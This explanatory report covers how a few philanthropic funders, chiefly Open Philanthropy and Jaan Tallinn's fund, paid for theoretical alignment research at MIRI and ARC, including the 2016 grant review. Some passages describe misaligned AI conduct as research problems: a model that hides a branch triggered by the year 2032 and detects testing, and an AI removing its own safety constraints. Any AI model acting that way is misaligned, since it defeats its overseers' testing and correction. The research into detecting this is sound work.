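# The Dependence of Theoretical Alignment Research on a Few Philanthropic Funders

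## What is theoretical alignment research, and why does it rely on donors?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Theoretical alignment research is work on this problem that relies mainly on definitions, proofs and conceptual argument. Researchers focus mostly on very capable systems, whose behaviour people could no longer check case by case, and try to work out what would have to be true of such a system for people to have good reason to trust it. Small nonprofits have done most of this work. The best known are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), both in Berkeley, California. Neither has a product to sell, and a handful of philanthropic donors have provided most of their funding.

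Most people in the field do empirical alignment research, training, testing or inspecting existing AI models. An empirical team might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and then count how often a determined user can still get round the refusal. This takes days or weeks, but the result applies only to the model tested. A theorist is more likely to take a proposed safety method and look for a reason why it would fail in some future system. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reject an algorithm once they can describe any plausible way it could eventually fail, so they rule out most candidates before anyone writes code. ARC admits that this may exclude methods that would have worked because real networks happen to have some helpful structure, but it lets its researchers get through many ideas quickly.

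The case for theoretical alignment research rests on the worry that test results may not show how an intelligent system will behave in new situations. Abram Demski, who used to work at MIRI, argues in his mentor profile for MATS, a research training programme, that intelligence makes observations harder to generalise, because an intelligent agent can break a pattern that held in every test, sometimes on purpose. More tests of the same kind do not remove that worry, but an argument about how the system works might.

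### Agent foundations and the tiling problem

Agent foundations is the study of what idealised reasoning, goals and decision-making are, and MIRI's researchers did more than anyone to develop it. Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game who never has to think about being part of the game. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than its environment, so it cannot hold a full model of it. It also has to reason about itself, and it is made of parts that it can alter. One problem the paper describes is "robust delegation", in which an agent builds a more intelligent successor and has to make sure that the successor will not use its intelligence against its maker.

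Demski has since concentrated on a version of this called the tiling problem. The name comes from the picture of an agent that makes a similar or slightly better copy of itself, which makes another, and so on in a repeating pattern (*Tiling agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of this research appears). *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) defines tiling in terms of a predecessor, the system before a change, and a successor, the system after it. Usually these are one system at two different times. A set of properties "tiles" if its presence in both predecessor and successor guarantees that no self-modification will change those properties. The interesting properties are the ones that affect safety. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the opportunity, its designers are in effect fighting it and must never give it that opportunity. Demski therefore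 thinks the problem is worth solving even for systems whose designers don't intend to let them modify themselves.

One example of a theoretical result comes from the Australian National University. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own goals. It concludes that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals. Suppose an agent whose task is to keep a warehouse in order could change its goal to doing nothing. If it scores the future by the new goal, the change looks excellent, because doing nothing is easy. An agent that uses its current goal instead foresees an untidy warehouse and leaves the goal alone. The same reasoning would lead an agent that began with a bad goal to keep it.

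Most of the difficulty is that an agent cannot anticipate in detail what a more intelligent successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds. In formal logic, the natural basis for this trust would be a proof that everything the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. A system that proved this for every P could prove anything, including falsehoods. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that a self-modifying AI therefore cannot affirm the soundness of its own reasoning before the change, so it has no basis for affirming the soundness of a successor that reasons in the same way. One way to avoid this problem is to let the successor prove theorems without taking actions, but the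 problem is much harder if the successor must also act.

Demski no longer puts much hope in the purely logical version. In the discussion beneath *Seeking Collaborators*, he wrote that probabilistic guarantees seem strong enough, and that it makes more sense to prove things about a system's overall safety than about the safety of every action. MIRI researchers had earlier devised the reflective oracle, which lets an agent hold consistent probabilities about itself, but it assumes that computations can look ahead to the output of any other computation. An agent that can foresee everything its successor will do can easily trust it, so this assumption removes the hard part of the problem. Later results have weakened such assumptions. Demski (2026) explains in *Understanding Trust project update* that his 2024 paper with two co-authors treated self-modification as a special class of actions with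 known and certain effects, while the 2025 sequel gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls the sequel an incremental improvement.

In 2024 he judged that tiling results were still far from yielding concrete, non-obvious advice about real systems. As far as he knew, everyone else who had worked on tiling had stopped, and nobody was paying him for his work on it.

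### ARC's programme: from heuristic arguments to matching sampling

ARC asks how often a given neural network would do something catastrophic. The obvious method is to run the network many times and count, but this can miss behavior that the tests never trigger. *Low probability estimation*, by ARC's Jacob Hilton (2025), gives the example of a model that behaves perfectly except when it finds signs in its input that the year is 2032, when it does something quite different. Testers can forge newspaper articles with later dates, but an intelligent system may well spot the inconsistencies and conclude that somebody is testing it. Someone who could read the network's internal structure might find this behavior without triggering it.

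A mathematical proof that the branch does not exist would be ideal, but such proofs are very hard to find because they must rule out every possible coincidence. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed using something weaker, which they called heuristic arguments, modeled on how number theorists guess. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody knows how to calculate directly how often x and x + 2 are both prime. Without any information about how the two events are related, number theorists presume they are independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives about 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N pairs of "twin primes" below N.

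New arguments can change the estimate. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Together, all the known corrections of this kind raise the estimate by about 30 per cent. Some corrections are much larger. Before any correction, the same reasoning predicts just as many prime pairs of the form x and x + 1, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

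Christiano and colleagues wanted a program that reasons like this about any formal question. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and confirms the statement only if the proof is valid. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a statement and any number of arguments and always return a best guess, which it would revise as new arguments arrived. They listed six properties it should have, including never contradicting a proof, ignoring irrelevant arguments, and multiplying probabilities when no argument connects them. They knew of no estimator that had all six.

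For some years ARC had no yardstick for progress on this problem. In 2025 it adopted one, which Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out: an estimate drawn from a network's structure should be at least as good as an estimate drawn from running the network on random inputs. The post has a simple example of why structure should help. Suppose that an output counts as catastrophic only when three conditions hold together, that each condition holds on one input in a million, and that someone has established, from the internals of the model, that the three are independent. Then

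P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

A tester who relies on random inputs needs about 10¹⁸ runs to expect a single catastrophe, which takes more than thirty years at a billion runs a second. A tester who knows that the three conditions for catastrophe are independent can estimate each one separately with about a million runs. That takes roughly 3 × 10⁶ runs in total, or three thousandths of a second at the same speed. Both the saving and the risk come from relying on that independence. If two of the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate, and the tester could not detect the error from the three separate estimates.

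ARC generalised the idea into what it calls the matching sampling principle. A tester who runs a network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the results can expect a squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. ARC conjectures that every type of network has an estimator, and every setting of the network's weights has a short explanation of its structure, such that the estimator, given the explanation, is at least as accurate as sampling in about the same computing time. ARC requires this accuracy on average over many randomly chosen questions about the same network, because an explanation for a single question could just contain the answer. The explanation is a formal object for an algorithm to process, and it may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to a person.

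The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC defines only informally. Roughly, it must never assume that the cases it has not examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs and the only available argument suggests that its average output is zero, but it returns 1 on all hundred inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, because nobody has given a reason why those hundred inputs should be typical. This restriction matters for the model waiting for 2032, because a sampler would wrongly assume that the model always behaves as it does in tests. Later work calls the task mechanistic estimation. ARC aims only to match sampling in general, because some networks have no structure to exploit. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on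 trained networks, which have plenty of structure.

The programme has produced one substantial published result on neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of neural network, with random weights. Their algorithm summarises the known distribution of inputs by its mean, covariances and some higher-order statistics called cumulants, then calculates how each layer changes that summary, without running any inputs through the network. For networks of fixed depth and width n, they proved that the algorithm's running time grows as n/ε² for a small enough error ε, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, their methods outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, in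 some cases by a factor of more than 100, and the advantage grew for rarer events.

A network with random weights has not learned anything, so the result is some way from a safety tool. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says the method also fails as networks get deeper, and offers at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on it. Trained networks are harder still. Hilton reported that when ARC tried to estimate rare outputs of small trained language models, the methods that used internal structure beat plain sampling but lost to more sophisticated sampling.

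### Why companies pay for so little of it

A company that paid for either programme would receive papers and code that its competitors could read on the same day. Wu and colleagues put their software online with the paper. Economists call such research a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so each potential buyer would prefer that somebody else did. Secrecy does little to solve this problem. MIRI kept part of its research private for a time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, written after MIRI closed its agent foundations team, Demski (2024) recalls that it was never clear what would happen if the secret work succeeded, and he thinks the loss of outside feedback slowed the research significantly.

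The work is a long way from products, too. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by one of its researchers, describes the pipeline that ARC hopes to build. Software would monitor a model during training and record structure as it forms, an estimator would use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and further training would reduce that probability. ARC has estimators for random networks, but it does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and it has spent little time on the messy inputs that real users type. One optional component, a tool for telling whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons, has no mathematical definition yet. A company about to release a model cannot use any of this. The work by Wu and colleagues is a partial exception, because they also used their estimates to train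 small networks in simple settings. A substitute for sampling that reduced the compute needed for training would have obvious commercial value if it worked at scale.

A buyer also can't easily tell whether the money is well spent. An empirical safety team can show that a model fails less often than it did last quarter. A theorist may have nothing to show for years except a clearer statement of the problem, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from a dead end. The same ARC researcher expects it will be years before ARC can test its techniques for choosing what a model should be aligned to. The matching sampling principle has made the work somewhat easier to judge, because anyone can now measure whether an estimator beats sampling on a given network. But funders still have to form their own opinion about whether success on random networks will ever lead to safe AI.

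The companies' published research fits this account. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney and Guest, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None fell under "safety by design", the category for intrinsically safe systems, such as those with formal proofs about how they will behave. Delaney and Guest listed this category among the gaps that company incentives seemed unlikely to fill. The finding is only suggestive, because the category partly overlaps with theoretical alignment research but does not match it, and the count excludes unpublished work.

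The companies do employ some theorists, however. Tom Everitt, the lead author of the self-modification result, went on to work at Google DeepMind. Companies also have a motive that the public-good argument leaves out, since one that takes seriously the possibility that its own models will become dangerous would want a solution even if its rivals got it free. And they pay for some research elsewhere. OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a British-led fund for independent alignment research, whose subjects include computational complexity, game theory and cryptography. In its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says that companies are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while conceptual and theoretical ideas "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It adds that foundational work would matter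 most if today's dominant methods turned out not to scale. OpenAI thus makes a good case for somebody to fund theory, while explaining why it would not expect to do all of it in-house.

### Who else can pay

That leaves governments, universities, individual donors and large foundations. Governments have begun to fund the research, chiefly through the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that the UK AI Security Institute runs with public, corporate and philanthropic backers. Universities pay the salaries of academics who are interested in the field, as the Australian result shows. Individuals give small sums directly to researchers, or very large ones through organisations that select grants for them. For most of the field's history, large private donations have mattered most.

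The biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process that mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Both funders recur throughout the history of MIRI and ARC. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, describes these two and about ten others. The table gives the main figures from a revised version on Manifund, a website where researchers post projects and donors publicly choose among them.

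| Funder | What it is | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Good Ventures | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors, with some funds of its own | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
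| SFF | Grant process, mainly for Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $64 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Fast-moving fund with several donors | about $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | Open grant platform | $6 million | $8 million |
| Transformative AI Fund | Small grants, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million |

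These sums cover all of AI safety, including policy work and training programmes, and only a small part has gone to theory. Some money is counted twice because funders give through one another. The forecasts are also uncertain. Between the two versions of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the 2026 figure for Longview fell from $350 million to $200 million, and the figure for SFF roughly doubled. The compiler was struck that the large funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. The bulletin notes that the public prominence of AI had not yet brought in much money from donors new to the cause.

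The terms of a grant matter a good deal to researchers who cannot promise a result by a given date. Recipients can spend a general support grant as they see fit, but must spend a restricted grant on a particular project. An organisation's reserves are the money it holds, often stated as how long it could keep spending at its current rate if every donor left. A group that spends $2 million a year and has $3 million in the bank has reserves of eighteen months. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a group that has no charity of its own. One reason to route gifts through a charity is tax. When Demski asked readers to support him through the subscription site Patreon, one of them suggested that he also apply through Manifund so that American taxpayers could deduct their gifts.

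A simple count of donors is a poor guide to how dependent an organisation is, because a hundred small donors may matter less than one large one. A better measure is the effective number of funders, 1/Σs², where s is each funder's share of the total and Σ means that one adds up the squares of all the shares. It equals 1 when a single funder pays for everything. For three funders:

- Shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent: 1/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) ≈ 1.5
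- Equal shares of one third: 1/(1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 3

Based on the 2025 figures in the table, AI safety philanthropy as a whole had an effective number of about 1.8 funders, although eight gave money that year. The number rises to about 3 in the 2026 forecasts, which include the smaller and newer funders in the revised bulletin. Most of the increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation's arrival and Longview's growth.

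The result depends on who counts as a separate funder. Lightcone Commons, a grant process announced in 2026 that expects to give $45 million in its first year, got its initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Counting it separately raises the effective number of funders, even though much of its money comes from donors already on the list. Longview's row has the opposite problem because it combines several wealthy people, any of whom could stop giving while the others continued.

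## Who paid for agent foundations at MIRI, and on what reasoning?

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For more than ten years its staff mostly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2013 it adopted its present name and turned mainly to technical research, which individuals mostly paid for over the following years. MIRI reported about $1.6 million in revenue for 2015: $960,000 from two fundraising drives, $467,000 from gifts at other times of year and only $167,000 from grants. By 2020 it was spending $7.7 million a year, and Open Philanthropy was covering more than half. In 2021, two donors from the cryptocurrency world together gave it $20 million.

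The table gives the main sums, as MIRI or the funder announced them.

| Year | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 263 donors, summer fundraiser | $631,957 |
| 2016 | Blake Borgeson, an individual donor | $300,000 |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| 2016 | 251 donors, autumn fundraiser | $589,248 |
| 2017 | Anonymous cryptocurrency investor | $1.01 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years |
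| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 over two years |
| 2021 | The same anonymous investor | $15,592,829, released in stages to 2025 |
| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | $4,378,159 |

MIRI's summer 2015 fundraising drive shows what small donors could fund. Soares (2015), then MIRI's executive director, listed what the organization could do at each funding level. With $250,000, it could keep a year's money in reserve and add one to three people to its research team of five. With $500,000, it could grow to ten core researchers, and with $6 million, it could start a second team on a different approach. The drive raised more than $500,000. The average gift was about $2,400, but some were much larger because big donors who would normally have matched other people's gifts gave directly that summer.

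Open Philanthropy, like other donors, found MIRI's results hard to judge, and in 2016 it tried to settle the matter with a formal review.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to close much of MIRI's funding gap and pay for four to six more researchers. It asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five results from the previous eighteen months. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff, since the money would go on new hires. This also avoided older papers that Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-wrote ARC's paper on heuristic arguments, might have helped to write.

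Four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had the time or computing power to settle. One of the reviewers illustrated it with the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. In standard probability theory, the chance that this digit is a 7 is either 0 or 1, because the definition of π determines the answer, yet anyone who had to bet would put it at one in ten. *Inductive Coherence* gave a procedure whose probabilities respect the logical relations between statements. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* gave one that learns from statistical patterns among them. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft. The fourth, logical induction, was an unpublished result that MIRI wanted to keep confidential for the time being.

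The fifth result, *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, was closer to the tiling problem. In it, Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made HOL, a logic that theorem-proving software uses, reason about its own proofs. Löb's theorem rules this out in full generality, but given strong enough assumptions about infinite sets, their method lets a program check proofs about a successor that checks proofs about its own successor, and so on down to any fixed depth.

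Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Christiano (then at Berkeley), Jacob Steinhardt (Stanford), Chris Olah (Google Brain) and Dario Amodei (OpenAI). Two of them read each written paper. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, and assigned two to each paper except the one on HOL, for which it could find only one suitable person. MIRI presented logical induction in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, who spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda as a whole. Finally, the advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff met for a day to compare impressions.

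The HOL paper did best in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). An outside expert guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that the authors had not yet tried their method on an actual self-updating program. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem would ever matter in practice. One expected future AI systems to rely on rules of thumb, with formal logic as an occasional tool, and rated the paper less promising than most safety research. The other thought a system reasoning with probabilities could learn to trust itself from its record, much as people do, but still rated the work about as promising as other safety proposals.

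*Inductive Coherence* fared worse. Its guarantees describe what a reasoner will believe given unlimited time, and its algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially. One professor suspected that there was no general way to tell how close the algorithm's current answer was to its final one. An adviser added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computing would correct the mistake. This adviser would rather have started from a known fault in a real system, such as the way Q-learning, a popular method for training AI by reward, systematically overestimates how good its situation is. Researchers had corrected that fault, which improved performance.

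The advisers generally did not believe that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial to reducing AI risk. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, the leading systems all use deep learning, so that condition now looks much closer to being met. The reviewers found most of the work nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

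### Why a grant followed anyway

Open Philanthropy turned down the larger grant and gave $500,000 for one year, "despite our strong reservations". It gave the money partly because it doubted its own assessment of the research. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Few conventional funders were likely to step in, so if the review had underrated the research, a grant could make an unusually large difference.

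Most of the other reasons had little to do with agent foundations. MIRI had been writing about the value alignment problem in depth since at least 2001, when very few others were, and the advisers and decision-makers agreed that it deserved some support for this. It had also helped to start other organisations and had inspired researchers whom the funder respected. Its unusual pessimism seemed useful in a field where most people were building on standard methods. Some of its staff had just begun a second agenda, on machine learning, which the reviewers might have preferred. The grant was also partly compensation for the great deal of time MIRI's senior staff had given to the review.

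Open Philanthropy chose the size of the grant partly as a signal. It thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and settled on roughly what it expected to give good academic groups, though not the very best ones. This was meant to show that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing all its plans. It said that it would likely renew the grant the next year, but that it probably would not still be funding MIRI two or three years later without a stronger case for the research. MIRI had expected between $1.6 million and $2 million from other sources in 2016, so the grant would make up between a fifth and a quarter of its expected income.

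### MIRI's reply, and the other donors

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Before the reviews began, Soares sent the funder his predictions, which he later published. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 20 per cent chance of a good verdict from outside reviewers and *Asymptotic Convergence* an 8 per cent chance. He also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. One reviewer found serious gaps in its proofs but thought they could be fixed, and MIRI posted clarifications.

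Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, argued that the reviewers had looked for value in the wrong place. He thought neither of these papers was very interesting alone, and said MIRI had thought of them as a single result. Together they showed that the obvious way to respect logic and the obvious way to learn from patterns did not fit together, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. Soares also denied that the research assumed AI systems would be built on logic. He said his team used logic because it already had good tools for stating claims about what a program will do, which made it the simplest setting for studying a reasoner that cannot work everything out.

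Two disagreements lay behind this, and he thought they explained most of the difference between MIRI's priorities and those of the advisers. He expected aligning an AI more intelligent than people, without a principled understanding of how it reasons, to be much harder than the advisers did. He was also more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI is developed first. Reviewing individual papers could not have settled either disagreement.

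Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had told the funder not to expect impressive mathematics. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have such simple cores that a reader would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He may be right, but a funder who accepts this has few outward signs left to distinguish a deep idea from a trivial one.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MIRI was raising money that autumn, argued, roughly, that bad research was a likelier explanation than misunderstanding if even Dewey remained unconvinced after 100 hours. The critic could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, because two of the people involved in the review, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with MIRI before. Soares blamed a good part of the result on miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers under review were poor evidence of MIRI's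 technical ability, but its staff thought he was discounting only the outside reviews. Open Philanthropy also left out a MIRI paper that a leading AI conference accepted, because the paper did not meet the review's other criteria.

Some donors thought the verdict unfair. One, who gave to MIRI for the first time that winter, objected in particular to the comparison with a graduate student. The donor argued that founding a new field is slower than filling in the details of an established one, and that much of MIRI's contribution lay in framing problems precisely enough for others to work on them. The donor thought only some of the most talented doctoral students in mathematics at Oxford would have produced as much. The reviewers had also considered how MIRI framed its problems, and one professor's main complaint was that *Inductive Coherence* did not show why its definition was the right one.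 The donor shared some of the funder's doubts, and gave largely because other approaches to AI safety were growing quickly while MIRI was short of money.

MIRI was short of money partly because its usual supporters had held back. Four days before the end of the autumn drive, it had raised about $384,000, perhaps 35 to 60 per cent of what earlier drives had led it to expect. Soares worried that donors were leaving MIRI to Open Philanthropy, or were reading the grant as a hint to give less. The critic suspected that a mixed verdict from a respected funder had lowered people's opinion of MIRI. Nobody established which explanation was right, and MIRI had also run only one drive that year, compared with two in 2015. The drive ended about $160,000 short of its basic target of $750,000, and donors made up the difference by the end of December. At Open Philanthropy, Dewey and Nick Beckstead, who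 had led the review, both helped by listing MIRI among ten reasonable choices for individual donors.

### What changed in 2017

The critic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable, and lost. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to two developments.

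The more important development was a very positive review of logical induction, which MIRI had written up by then. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The other development was that Open Philanthropy had since made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI no longer risked looking like a special endorsement.

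Open Philanthropy's opinion of the research had improved less than the size of the grant might suggest. Its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw much better support for the weaker claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". A few months earlier, a member of its staff had estimated that MIRI's main line of theory, if it matured, had about a 10 per cent chance of significantly helping anyone build an aligned AI. At those odds, a grant is expected to do as much good as an equally expensive project that is certain to work only if success would be at least ten times as valuable. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival can easily believe that it would be.

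Outsiders could not check the new evidence. The funder had published the reviews of three papers in 2016, but when a sceptical reader asked about the 2017 review, it replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The funder based a grant more than seven times the size of the first largely on one private opinion, though it may well have judged the reviewer correctly.

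Open Philanthropy now aimed to pay for about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to fund more than half of any organisation's budget, so that other funders would stay involved and the organisation would keep its independence.

### A committee sets the amount

From 2019 a committee, rather than a single officer, decided how much Open Philanthropy should give MIRI. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers. Members read the organisations' submissions and discussed how much more money each could use. Each member then divided a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the answers.

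Averaging lets a few enthusiastic members raise a grant above what a majority would support. If five members would give an organisation nothing, $1 million, $1 million, $2 million and $6 million, the average is $2 million, although only two wanted to give that much. A majority vote would have stopped at $1 million. Open Philanthropy chose averaging to leave room for individual judgement, and the method suits research that most experts doubt and a few think vital.

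The funder said openly that it needed a committee because it found it hard to decide how much to grant its largest grantees in the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), and did not think it understood them well enough to hold them properly to account. It also believed that individual donors sometimes overestimated the depth of its investigations. Small donors to MIRI who were reassured by the large grants were therefore relying on less scrutiny than they may have thought.

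The committee's first award to MIRI, in February 2019, came on top of the 2017 grant. An addition that November brought the award to $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. A year later the committee awarded $7,703,750, again over two years. Both times, Open Philanthropy explained in a few lines that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and that the committee's pooled judgement had set the amount. It published no new argument for agent foundations. Much of the increase came from MIRI's growth, since its budget had tripled and half of it was now a much larger sum.

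The 2020 grant took Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget past half. Including the second part of the 2019 grant, about $1.06 million, MIRI (2020) put Open Philanthropy's support at $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. MIRI (2024) reported yearly expenses of between $5.4 million and $7.7 million from 2019 to 2023, with the peak in 2020, and projected $5.6 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy's money therefore covered between 57 and 67 per cent of what MIRI spent in 2020 and 2021, which is consistent with MIRI's estimate. Without it, MIRI would have had about $2.9 million a year for a budget of $7.3 million.

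Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* puts the foundation's share of the 2020 grant at $6,243,750. The remaining $1.46 million was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had agreed to support Open Philanthropy's grants for reducing long-term risks. Open Philanthropy later dropped the partnership and found other funders for Delo's share, so MIRI received the full amount, a protection it would not have had if Delo had promised it the money directly. That year MIRI also received only $300,000 of the $600,000 it expected from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a smaller charity.

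### The cryptocurrency gifts

In May 2021, an anonymous investor who had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017 gave it 3,001 MKR, tokens that carry voting rights in the cryptocurrency project MakerDAO. MIRI sold them for $15,592,829. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) mentions only one condition: MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in any year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025. The day before the announcement, Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 units of Ethereum's currency, worth $4,378,159. He had previously given more than $1 million in total.

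Together these gifts came to almost $20 million, compared with $14.6 million from Open Philanthropy's four general support grants between 2016 and 2020. In 2022, when its expenses were the lowest of the period, MIRI could have covered them all with the $2.5 million allowance and two thirds of Buterin's gift. It could therefore have carried on for several years without Open Philanthropy.

MIRI still depended on very few people. When one funder pays 60 per cent of a budget, the effective number of funders cannot exceed 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8, however many others share the rest. Of the large gifts available for 2020 and after, the anonymous investor supplied about 54 per cent, Open Philanthropy about 30 per cent and Buterin about 15 per cent. The effective number was therefore about 2.4, though counting small donors would raise it somewhat. On this measure, the windfall did little or nothing to diversify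 MIRI's funding. One anonymous person replaced Open Philanthropy as the largest supporter, and both new fortunes came from the same industry.

The anonymous gift was more secure than a grant that a funder could decline to renew, because MIRI already had the money and the yearly spending limit made it last. MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and December 2025. At the end of 2024, when it had already turned from alignment research to public communication and policy, it expected to hold $16 million, enough for just over two years. About a third of that was money from the anonymous gift that it was not yet allowed to spend.

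## Did agent foundations lose its home at MIRI for lack of money?

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. MIRI could have afforded to keep the team, but its leaders no longer believed that such research would produce results in time. Money became a serious problem for the researchers after they left and had to find their own funding.

### From research to public warnings

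MIRI had changed direction before. Its founders originally wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. They turned to alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong. Agent foundations became the main focus in 2013, but from 2017 to 2020 MIRI prioritized new research directions that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the new work had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale while its leaders looked for a better plan.

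They settled on a political plan. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in 2023, explained it in MIRI's January 2024 strategy update. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, which made them think there was less time left. In a poll in autumn 2023, the median MIRI researcher expected artificial general intelligence within nine years. The public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs was the magazine's most-read page for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

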